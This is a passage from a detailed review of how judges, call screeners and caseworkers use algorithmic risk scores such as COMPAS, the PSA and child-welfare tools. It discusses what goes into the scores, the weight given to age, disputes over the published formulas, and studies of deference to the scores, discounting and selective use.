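| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 for three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, drug offences | 8 | 5 for three adult felony convictions |
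| Virginia, sex offences | 12 | 8 for two or more felony arrests and up to three misdemeanour arrests |

Many people would be surprised that being 18 adds as much to a federal pretrial score as five felony convictions. But each row of the table compares age with only one item on the record, and a person with a serious record usually gets points for several. On the PSA, for example, a pending charge and an earlier sentence to incarceration each add points. The table shows that age counts about as much as one serious item on the record, or more, but not that it outweighs the whole record.

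Some tools don't use age directly. Stevenson and Slobogin name the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire, and the tools that Ohio and Indiana use for community supervision. A judge who learned from COMPAS to discount young defendants' scores could overcorrect after moving to a court that uses one of these tools, although their other inputs, such as employment, may still vary with age.

### The 137 questions

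Researchers who study COMPAS have also been wrong about what goes into it. The best-known mistake is about the number of inputs, and it spread through a study of whether COMPAS predicts better than ordinary people.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 people recruited online to predict which defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each person judged 50 real defendants from descriptions that gave only seven facts. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* reports that they were 63 percent accurate individually and 67 percent accurate when their answers were pooled, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67 percent.

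Whether algorithms outperformed people depended partly on the data. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms outperformed people in three other datasets.

Dressel and Farid made their result more striking by contrasting the two facts in their formula with "COMPAS with its 137 features". The 137 comes from the COMPAS questionnaire, but most of its questions don't affect the risk scores. Those questions assess needs, such as help with drugs or housing, that matter for planning a person's supervision. The January 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* from Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, called the claim "highly misleading" and said the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

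If an input is any fact about a person that enters the violence score formula and so can change the score, six is far too low a count and 137 is far too high. The developer's published formula has five components: current age, age at first arrest, and scales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. In its reply, Equivant didn't list its six inputs or explain why it counted six rather than five. Each scale is a subtotal of several answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, counted 9 items in the violence scale, 5 in noncompliance, and 12 in work and education, which makes 26 items besides the two ages.

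The larger number, 137, kept appearing anyway. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* said that COMPAS used all 137 features. Route Fifty wrote more carefully that it used some of the answers to a 137-item questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues, who criticised COMPAS for its complexity, wrote in a 2019 draft of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that it used 137 variables, and changed this to "up to 137" in the published version. After the developer objected, they agreed in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violence score used no more than 26.

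Other mistakes concern which facts count toward the score. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a November 2025 review, lists race and family background among the inputs to COMPAS. Neither is among the published components of COMPAS's two recidivism scores, although the questionnaire does ask whether the person's parents have been to jail. *Young and Dangerous* presents COMPAS as an example of machine learning, but Rudin and colleagues say it isn't.

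Mistakes like these could matter in court. The published components suggest that COMPAS's substance abuse scale enters the general score but not the violence score. A judge who believes that all 137 answers went into both scores might assume that the violence score already accounts for a defendant's drinking, and so not consider it separately. These authors' errors don't prove that judges make the same ones. But the authors had more time to look into COMPAS than a judge has before a hearing, and some of them still got its inputs wrong.

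### The dispute over the published formula

Rudin and colleagues went further and questioned whether the developer had described its own formula correctly. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the violence score as:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each *w* is a weight, which may differ between components. The minus signs mean that being older, or being first arrested at an older age, lowers the score. Taken literally, the formula is linear, so every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

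Rudin and colleagues tested this by examining the lowest violence score at each age in the Broward data. Those scores should belong to people with no record who had just been arrested for the first time. Their history adds nothing to the score, so any difference between the lowest score at 20 and the lowest at 40 should come from age alone. If the published formula were right, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

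Rudin and colleagues estimate that each year of age lowers the violence score by about 0.205 up to the age of 22, 0.070 from then until the mid-thirties, 0.040 until about 48, and 0.026 after that. A birthday at 19 therefore lowers the score about five times as much as one at 40. The people on this age curve were at their first arrest, so their current age and age at first arrest were the same, and the curve may combine the effects of both.

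This curve also provides a check on the example of James and Carl. With no record, an 18-year-old would score about −1.9 and a 40-year-old about −3.8. For the two men to score the same, Carl's record and circumstances would have to add about 1.9 points more than James's, which is over twice the standard deviation of the scores in Stevenson and Slobogin's data. A history like Carl's may add that much, but neither paper shows that it does. If the difference is smaller, James would get the higher violence score, which would strengthen Stevenson and Slobogin's complaint.

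Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. As Rudin and colleagues quote them, they said that the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that "appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope". In other words, the formula might convert age into something else before applying the weight, and the guide did not need to explain this. Rudin and colleagues answered that readers would naturally take the equation printed in the guide as the calculation. Their argument is stronger, because the printed equation does not show how quickly the effect of youth fades. A probation officer may not need the exact curve, but knowing that the effect fades quickly is useful when the person being scored is 19.

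The company's other criticisms were stronger. Rudin and colleagues had also reported that COMPAS scores depended only weakly on criminal history once they removed the effect of age. The company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers recounted using arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal more. They also lacked the answers on work, education and substance abuse. Their claim about criminal history is therefore much less secure than their claim about the shape of the age effect.

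They also criticized Stevenson and Slobogin. They said the earlier paper would have missed the curve because it used only linear models. This seems mistaken, because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, which lets the estimated effect bend in any direction. The other criticism, that missing inputs could distort the apparent effect of age, is right, and Stevenson and Slobogin had said so themselves. Despite their different methods, both teams found that the violence score depends heavily on age.

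A wrong assumption about age can also distort conclusions about race. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age groups and found that Black defendants were still more likely than white defendants to get a high score after accounting for age, gender and criminal history. It defended this finding in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* after the company criticized its statistics. Rudin and colleagues argue that groups this broad miss the steep fall in scores among the youngest adults, so an effect of age can look like an effect of race. When they used the curve instead, adding race barely improved their predictions of the score. Neither they nor ProPublica can settle whether race affects the score without seeing the real formula.

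It's just as hard to tell an error in the data from a factor that the formula weights in a surprising way. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery, who had the lowest possible violence score, 1 out of 10. Someone may have entered his record incorrectly, or the formula may have given him a low score because he was older. They could not tell which, and a judge who saw only the score would have even less information.

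### The case for keeping the formula secret

The developer has a commercial reason to keep COMPAS secret, beyond any wish to avoid criticism. The model took years of research to build, and Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting such work gives companies an incentive to do it. The company also says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring process. By 2020 it was trying to patent the model, which would have made it public while preventing rivals from copying it.

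The company also says in its guide that age "carries a lot of weight" in the violence score. It warns that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, could score medium or high without ever having been arrested for a violent offence. An official who had read those pages would already know the main point of Stevenson and Slobogin's paper.

But access for the agency doesn't help the defendant, and may not help the judge. In Wisconsin, the judge's report must include a notice that the company has kept the weights secret. Rudin and colleagues point out that this secrecy makes it hard to adjust for anything outside the formula. A judge who learns that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme cannot tell how much that should offset a high score without knowing what produced the score. They also doubt that the secrecy benefits the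 public much, since free and simple formulas appear to predict about as well as COMPAS. If so, the incentive argument is weak for COMPAS, though it could be stronger for a tool that predicted better.

Publishing the formula would not be enough to make judges understand it. Virginia's scoring sheets are public, and on the sheet for fraud and larceny, being young can add more points than having three felony convictions. Yet in a 2018 survey cited by Stevenson and Slobogin, only 29 percent of the state's judges said they were very familiar with the risk tool, and 22 percent said they were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The survey measured general familiarity, so it cannot show how many judges knew about the points for age.

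Stevenson and Slobogin want each report to name the three factors that contributed most to that person's score, which is a more modest proposal than full disclosure. James's report would list his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. Carl's would list the current assault charge, the earlier violent convictions and his time in prison. A company could provide this without releasing its weights, but it would first have to decide what to compare each person with. Age stands out as the reason for James's score when he is compared with the average defendant, but it does not explain why he scored higher than another 18-year-old.

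## The view that users mostly discount scores or follow them selectively

Several researchers who have interviewed judges or studied their sentencing records doubt that the score often affects the decision, although both of the other views assume that it has an effect. The researchers describe judges who barely look at the score, or who cite it when it supports what they already wanted to do. If the researchers are right, teaching judges what drives a score will change few decisions, and warnings about deferring too much will mostly reach judges who don't.

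### A tool that Pennsylvania judges ignored

Pennsylvania's courts introduced a sentencing risk tool in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal judges, probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five of the judges called it "useless" or "worthless". The commission's own analysis also found that the tool had made no difference.

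The tool's formula gives each person 0 to 18 points based on age, gender, criminal record and type of offence. The judge never sees the points. A box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the person is low or high risk, and "NA" if the person is in between. The "Additional Information" label is supposed to prompt the judge to order a presentence report, which might then show that the person is suitable for an alternative to prison.

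Pruss attributes judges' limited use of the tool more to how the courts and the commission work than to distrust of algorithms. Judges had settled habits about presentence reports. Some ordered one for every trial case, others almost never did, and none wanted to change. In many counties, including the two largest, the reports mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The commission had also stopped showing judges the score after years of public criticism, so they learned very little from the label. Few judges had learned how the tool worked, partly because the pandemic disrupted the training. One judge phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool.

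Many of the judges had principled objections, and about half worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity. But these concerns tended to come up later in the interviews, and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. Several wanted more information than the tool gave them, including how it had reached its result.

Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. She thinks they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, which makes their indifference more striking. Her study is good evidence that a state can spend a decade building a tool that changes nothing, but it is much weaker evidence about whether judges defer to scores, because these judges were given no scores. They couldn't tell from the label "Additional Information" whether the formula had rated a defendant among the safest or the most dangerous, because both groups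 get the same label. One judge said those words might still raise concern about how dangerous a defendant was.

### Uneven use in Virginia

Virginia gives its judges a clearer recommendation. Its tool covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. If the person scores below a cutoff, the tool recommends an alternative, such as probation, treatment, or a short jail term instead of prison. Otherwise, the guideline sentence stands. The judge may disregard the result either way.

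*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examined a year of these cases, ending in 2016. Judges gave an alternative sentence to 42.2 percent of the 3,396 people the tool rated low risk and to 23.4 percent of the 4,020 it rated higher risk, so the sentence matched the tool's result in 61 percent of cases. About 52 percent would have matched by chance, given the overall rates of alternative sentences and low-risk ratings. Some of the nine-point difference must come from judges independently reaching the same conclusion from the criminal record, which the tool also uses.

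The averages also conceal enormous differences between judges. One judge gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 percent.

Garrett and Monahan then surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit court judges, and 85 replied. About half said they "always" or "almost always" considered the tool's result when sentencing drug and property offenders, and about a third said they "usually" did. One judge said they paid the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." About half of the judges said they relied equally on the tool and on their own experience, while a third said they relied mainly on experience.

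Most of the judges who replied said they took the tool into account, yet judges as a whole gave most low-risk offenders the usual sentence. A shortage of alternatives explains part of this. Seven in ten respondents said their area had too few treatment programmes and similar options, and three-quarters said that having more would change how they sentenced. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges used alternatives to incarceration more in districts with more treatment available. In the sentencing records, a judge who believes a low score but has nowhere to send the offender looks the same as a judge who ignored the score, so the records probably overstate how much judges discount the tool.

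Discounting a score can do good or harm, depending on what the score gets wrong. Virginia's judges, for example, in effect protected young defendants when they resisted a tool that adds many points for youth. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimated that if the judges had followed the tool more fully, the largest change would have been higher incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

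By contrast, Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho, who found more reoffending when judges jailed people despite a tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail. Ho concludes that following such recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. But judges may have jailed those people because of warning signs the tool missed, which could also explain the higher reoffending.

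### Scores as justification

Judges at bail hearings often see a risk score and have only a few minutes to decide. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled these hearings in four large American courts and spent 50 hours observing one of them. Nearly all the judges found some use for the scores, but they chose when to rely on them.

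Judges decided when to follow a score partly by their own sense of which charges were serious. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and a high score. She dismissed the score because it was based on a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her hear the case of a man with a low score who faced a felony charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. Garcia interrupted the public defender, who was citing the score, and ordered the man detained.

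This isn't necessarily bias. Garcia said that the scores took no account of weapons, and a judge should consider important facts that the formula leaves out. But the tools in all four courts counted current charges in some form, so a judge who overrides a score because the charge is serious may be counting the charge twice. The judge can only tell by knowing how the formula uses the charge.

Judges also thought about their reputations. They feared that a defendant they released would make the news for a new crime, while nobody would report on a defendant they detained unnecessarily. A score offered some protection, and one judge admitted using it to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the decisions. When a score was inconvenient, the judges would say they were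 ruling "despite" it and give another reason.

Esthappan also cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that supports this account with court data. Judges were more likely to override the tool with harsher conditions after a prominent incident, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime. Judges learned nothing about the next defendant from such an incident, so it is hard to argue that they overrode the tool because they had better information.

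The interviews are weaker evidence about what influenced the judges' decisions. A judge who cites a score to justify a release may have decided before looking at it, or may have needed the score to feel safe deciding that way. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. As in Wisconsin's bail hearings, many of those decisions might have been the same without the tool.

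### Three Dutch experiments

Interviews and court records rarely show what a person would have decided without the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands that come closer to showing this. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance and a short written evaluation from a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

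| Participants | Number | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, algorithm's score | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among civil servants was statistically significant, and they followed the algorithm less than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, by which they mean that people did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert.

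Few people followed a score against other evidence, which would be automation bias in the usual sense even if they trusted experts just as much. In the first experiment, 11.5 percent of those given an algorithm's score let the lowest-scoring teacher go. Almost as many, 11.2 percent, chose the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so a low score seems to have added very little to a teacher's chance of being let go.

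The flight simulator experiments found the opposite, probably partly because the tasks were different. The students were busy operating a joystick, whereas the Dutch participants had only one decision to make and could hardly miss the conflicting evidence in the same small table as the score. A judge who has to find such evidence in a long file is more likely to miss it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that people may defer more as they get used to algorithms that usually work, as pilots have.

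The second experiment also tested selective adherence to scores that fit an ethnic stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a typical Dutch one for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent let her go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in just the predicted direction.

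A larger problem with reading this as selective use of an algorithm is that most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among them, 12.9 percent let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go, compared with 6.2 percent for the Dutch teacher. Among participants who thought the scores came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The experiment was too small to establish that the consultant and algorithm groups differed, but it offers little direct evidence about algorithms. Also, only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name, so participants who were prejudiced against her and ignored the score would have produced the same result.

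The civil servants did the reverse, letting the lowest-scoring teacher go 5.0 percent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent when she had the Dutch one. Weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of government algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, although the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey linked to their employer.

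### Responses that differ by race

Studies of risk scores themselves provide stronger evidence of selective use. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online workers each assess 25 real defendants, estimating the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. One group saw only a profile of the defendant, including race, while the other also saw the estimate of a risk tool that Green and Chen had built. Their measure of the tool's influence was similar to Bogert and colleagues' measure of the weight on advice, with 0 for ignoring the tool and 1 for matching it, but they compared the two groups' average estimates for each defendant instead of one person's first and second guesses.

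The tool's average influence was 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people mostly discount scores. But its influence varied with the direction of the score and the defendant's race. When the tool gave a higher risk than people would have guessed, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it gave a lower risk, its influence was about 0.6 for both. The difference is small in percentage points. Where the tool raised estimates, it raised them by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this gap was not statistically significant when Green and Chen compared defendants' averages.

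Green and Chen also found that people who had seen the tool's estimate gave a higher one in 30 percent of assessments of Black defendants and 22 percent of assessments of white defendants. Race had no significant effect on these departures once they took the other facts into account. People went above the tool for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and the Black defendants had more of both on average, but the tool had already counted these. Much of the apparent racial selectivity is therefore double counting, which someone with no prejudice could do by not realising what was already in the score.

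Evidence from real courts is mixed. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk tool before deciding on bail, and judges clearly discounted it. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 percent, then fell back towards its old level. The analysis Green and Chen cite found no effect on racial disparities, but a 2019 study of Kentucky cited by Pruss found that disparities grew because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

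### Advice that goes unused

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found much less influence from algorithmic advice than Green and Chen did. They gave laypeople descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, and answered again. The prediction had only a small effect on their answers, mostly moving them toward predicting no new crime.

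The researchers then tried to make participants use the program's advice more, but only paying them to follow it worked. Paying them for correct answers made no difference, and neither did telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, even when the program's early advice was mostly right.

Advice moves percentage estimates more easily than yes-or-no answers, as in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, which partly explains the contrast with Green and Chen's 0.61. A bail decision is closer to a yes-or-no answer, so a score may change how a judge sees a defendant without changing the decision.

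Professionals who can choose whether to use a tool may not open it at all. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave public defenders software to predict the sentence a client would get. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences better than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences. In interviews, some said they distrusted a program that lacked information they had. Others doubted that it would help enough to justify changing how they worked.

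Practical obstacles can keep even interested lawyers from using such software. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that public defenders named cost, office policies, confidentiality and output quality as barriers to using AI. A judge whose paperwork already includes a risk score doesn't have to open a separate program, so the defenders' experience is more relevant to optional software than to scores in court.

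### What low use can hide

People who think users defer too much can reasonably reply that judges who say they ignore a score may not know how it affects them. In the COMPAS experiment with falsified scores, the displayed number moved people's ratings even though nobody had told them to follow it. This objection applies to the judges in Virginia and in Esthappan's four courts, but not to the Pennsylvania judges, who had no number to anchor on.

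Green and Chen found some evidence that people are aware of a score's influence. Participants who reported relying more on the tool generally had relied on it more. This shows that people can roughly rank themselves by how much they rely on the tool, but it doesn't show that those who report no influence are right.

A low average effect can also hide complete deference in some cases. Suppose a judge hears 100 bail cases, decides 80 without considering the score, and follows the score in the 20 that seem doubtful. If the judge would otherwise have decided half of those 20 differently, the score changed only 10 decisions in 100, even though it determined bail in all 20 doubtful cases.

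One judge Esthappan interviewed said that when he had time, he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. When he had just rushed into court and had not read the file, he went straight to the number. A judge like this could truthfully say that he questions the scores, and a study of his decisions on slower days would confirm it.

Virginia judges gave most low-risk offenders the usual sentence, but the state's sentencing records suggest that the label does influence some judges. Pruss cites a finding by Stevenson and Doleac that sentences differed sharply between people who scored just above and just below the worksheet's low-risk cutoff. Those people should be nearly alike, so the recommendation itself is the most likely cause of the difference.

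## What users believe goes into a score

The three views assume different things about what users know. Stevenson and Slobogin's argument depends on judges not realising how much youth counts, because a judge who knows can allow for it. The view that users defer too much doesn't depend on ignorance, since a judge can know the formula and still not open the file. A user who discounts a score may have a good reason or may misunderstand what the score contains. The most detailed evidence comes from child welfare, where researchers have watched staff use risk scores and compared what the staff said with what the tool used.

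### Three ways to measure what users know

The most direct method is to ask users to list a tool's inputs or rank them by weight. A checklist needs some false items, because otherwise an officer could identify every real input by ticking everything. For a ranking question, researchers also have to define importance. In the invented tool, age has the largest weight but explains none of the differences in a youth court, so one officer could rank age first, another could rank it last, and both could be right. Someone who answers a questionnaire correctly may still not think of those facts during a hearing.

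Another method is to describe a new case and ask the user to predict its score. This tests whether users can apply what they know, but they can predict well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a tool counts earlier reports to child protection, and an officer thinks it counts the parents' criminal records. If families with earlier reports usually have criminal records too, and families without them usually don't, the officer's predictions will mostly be good. Researchers can expose the mistake with pairs of cases that differ in only one fact.

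Researchers can also record what people say while they decide, either by asking them to think aloud or by taping their meetings. This captures the beliefs people use, but only the ones they mention. If nobody mentions age, they may not know it affects the score, or they may think it too obvious to say.

### Guessing the inputs in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a child abuse and neglect hotline and recommend which reports to investigate, and a supervisor then decides. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

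Most of the county staff who used the tool knew very little about how it worked, even after years of using it. They had learned how to run it, but few could remember anyone telling them which facts it used or how much each one counted. The county had published documents about the tool online, but it deliberately told staff little because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

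The staff worked out what they could for themselves by betting informally on what a score would be, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a particular family member to see what changed. Their predictions were often accurate. Kawakami and colleagues also compared the staff's beliefs with the tool's documentation.

| What staff thought raised the score | What the tool did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Earlier referrals raised the score |
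| A younger alleged victim | Infants, toddlers and preschool children raised it more than teenagers |
| More people on the report | More parents, perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Mental health treatment | Substance abuse raised it slightly, and neurotic disorders lowered it slightly |
| Criminal history | Juvenile probation for the alleged victim raised it |
| Welfare records | These stopped being an input in November 2018 |

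The staff were right about several inputs and wrong about at least one. Some knew that the broad type of the current allegation affected the score, while others thought the allegation made little or no difference.

Some of the mistakes in the table are less clear-cut than they look. A weight describes how the score changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. Adding a child to a report may also add a victim or a history of referrals, so a call screener could correctly remember scores rising when children were added. Families on welfare may also have high scores because of other facts in their records, so staff could be right that these families score high but wrong about the reason.

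Users' beliefs about what drives a score can affect whether they discount it. One supervisor said that public assistance and crime were the driving factor behind high scores, and that they didn't mean a child was in danger. But the formula no longer includes welfare records, so a supervisor who discounts a family's score because of them is correcting for a factor that isn't in it.

Using the tool corrected some beliefs. One call screener said allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an existing case and saw the score go up. But a supervisor who saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data had no way to learn from the drop. Surprises like this made some staff think the tool was unreliable.

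Keeping the formula from staff didn't entirely prevent the behaviour the county feared. One worker believed that the type of allegation counted, and was wary of entering too many allegations if they would raise the score unfairly. What workers believe about the inputs can therefore change the score itself, as well as how they read it.

The study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on interviews alone. One call screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although the score wasn't high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

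Kawakami and colleagues could not tell how accurately staff judged the size of each input's effect on the score. Staff wanted to know more about these effects, and one asked for the three things that most influenced each score. Stevenson and Slobogin propose giving judges the same information.

### Explaining away scores in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In these meetings, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, and those teams were supposed to look at it only after reaching a first decision.

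These caseworkers also guessed scores. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and kept that guess after hearing that the family's history wasn't too bad. The teams expected a long history to produce a high score, and they seldom changed their minds when the score surprised them. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score. Higher scores also didn't make a decision to investigate significantly more likely.

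Caseworkers instead said the score was wrong because it relied too much on the family's past, gave too much weight to particular facts such as alcohol abuse, or missed the context. For example, it might not reflect whether the person making the report was trustworthy or whether the family was already getting help.

The developers' own report makes it possible to check some of these explanations. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, list 460 possible inputs:

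| Type of information | Number of possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Public benefits | 218 |
| Child welfare history, including juvenile justice cases | 155 |
| Age and gender | 51 |
| People named in the current report and their roles | 26 |
| Active court and child welfare cases | 10 |

The caseworkers were right that the tool relied on history and lacked context. It counted the people in the current report but had no description of what happened. In one case, a child was injured in an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker correctly said that the score didn't include the injury.

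The teams wrongly expected parents' criminal records to raise the score. Eiermann and colleagues say that the tool didn't use them, although the developers' list of inputs does include active court cases and earlier juvenile justice cases. The mistake is understandable, because the teams reviewed criminal records and child welfare history together and called both "priors". One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, which the formula probably hadn't counted either.

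Their claims about alcohol are harder to check. Drinking isn't on the developers' list, but the tool counted earlier referrals by reason, and some of those may have involved alcohol. Vaithianathan and colleagues don't publish the weights, so it is also impossible to tell whether the tool gave history too much weight. Many of the 460 inputs may have had no effect, because the statistical method sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero.

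Public benefits made up almost half of the possible inputs, yet none of the explanations Eiermann and colleagues quote mentions them. The training had covered benefits, but some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the materials. Caseworkers may not have known benefits counted, or they may have known and not said so.

The transcripts may record excuses as well as beliefs. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its decision, even though a score that relies too much on history has that flaw whether or not it matches. If the caseworkers were mainly defending decisions they had already made, teaching them which inputs the score uses might change their explanations but not their decisions.

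Staff elsewhere have responded more to scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This is good evidence that the score affected decisions, but supervisors could have used it well without knowing what went into it.

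### What people expect from a computer judge

People who know nothing about a tool may fall back on general ideas about how computers decide. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) examined these ideas in six experiments with 2,664 Americans. In the first four, participants read about a bus company on trial for killing a woman's dog, and predicted whether a human judge or an autonomous computer would convict it. The evidence was either witness testimony about the accident or the company's share of the buses in the area. That share is a base rate, which describes a group and not the particular event.

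In the first four experiments, participants thought that both a human judge and a computer would convict more readily on testimony. The researchers had expected them to think that the human would prefer testimony and the computer would treat both kinds of evidence alike.

The expected difference appeared in the fifth experiment, which used only text, while the first four had included cartoons. The sixth compared the two formats. Participants rated how likely a judge was to punish a taxi company, on a seven-point scale. Those who read only text rated the human judge 0.72 points more likely to punish on testimony than on a base rate, and the computer 0.05 points more likely. Among participants who also saw cartoons of the judges, the differences were 0.76 points for the human and 0.47 for the computer.

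In all six experiments, participants expected the computer to be more likely than the human to act on uncertain evidence. In the second experiment, they rated the computer's likelihood of convicting at 5.30 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for the human judge.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about risk scores. The participants weren't judges, the imaginary computer made the whole decision, and there was no real formula to compare their answers with. But the cartoons changed what participants expected the computer to weigh, so a survey of judges might also get different answers depending on how it presents the tool.

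### What American courts show judges

Whether a judge can learn the inputs depends partly on what the court displays. The advocacy group Media Mobilizing Project asked American jurisdictions about this in interviews, some of them in 2017 and 2019. Some courts gave the judge the raw score and a breakdown of the factors. Others gave only a risk level and a recommendation, without explaining what produced them. In 20 of the 32 jurisdictions it counted, the judge and both lawyers could see the results. In Alachua County, Florida, nobody in the case saw the scores before hearing them in open court.

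The tools already described vary just as much, from Pennsylvania's vague label to the PSA report, which lists nine answers but doesn't show a judge how many points each one added.

Some of this information is public even if it isn't on the judge's form. *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) links to an online version of New York City's tool that shows its eight factors and how it scores each one. But a judge has to look it up, and most Virginia judges aren't very familiar with their state's tool even though its scoring sheets are public.

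### The missing study of judges

Interviews with judges provide more evidence about how they use a person's record than about what they think goes into the score. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with judges in three places that use the PSA. The judges looked at criminal background and past violence to decide how blameworthy someone was. The PSA uses the same kinds of facts to estimate risk, but a judge could know this and still consider them relevant to blame.

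In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight judges who regularly used the PSA to think aloud about invented cases. After each decision, they showed the judge how the tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as one fewer conviction. The judges first took these as real changes to the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying they had to decide about the actual person. This suggests that judges don't naturally ask how the formula works, but it doesn't show which inputs they would have named before seeing these changes.

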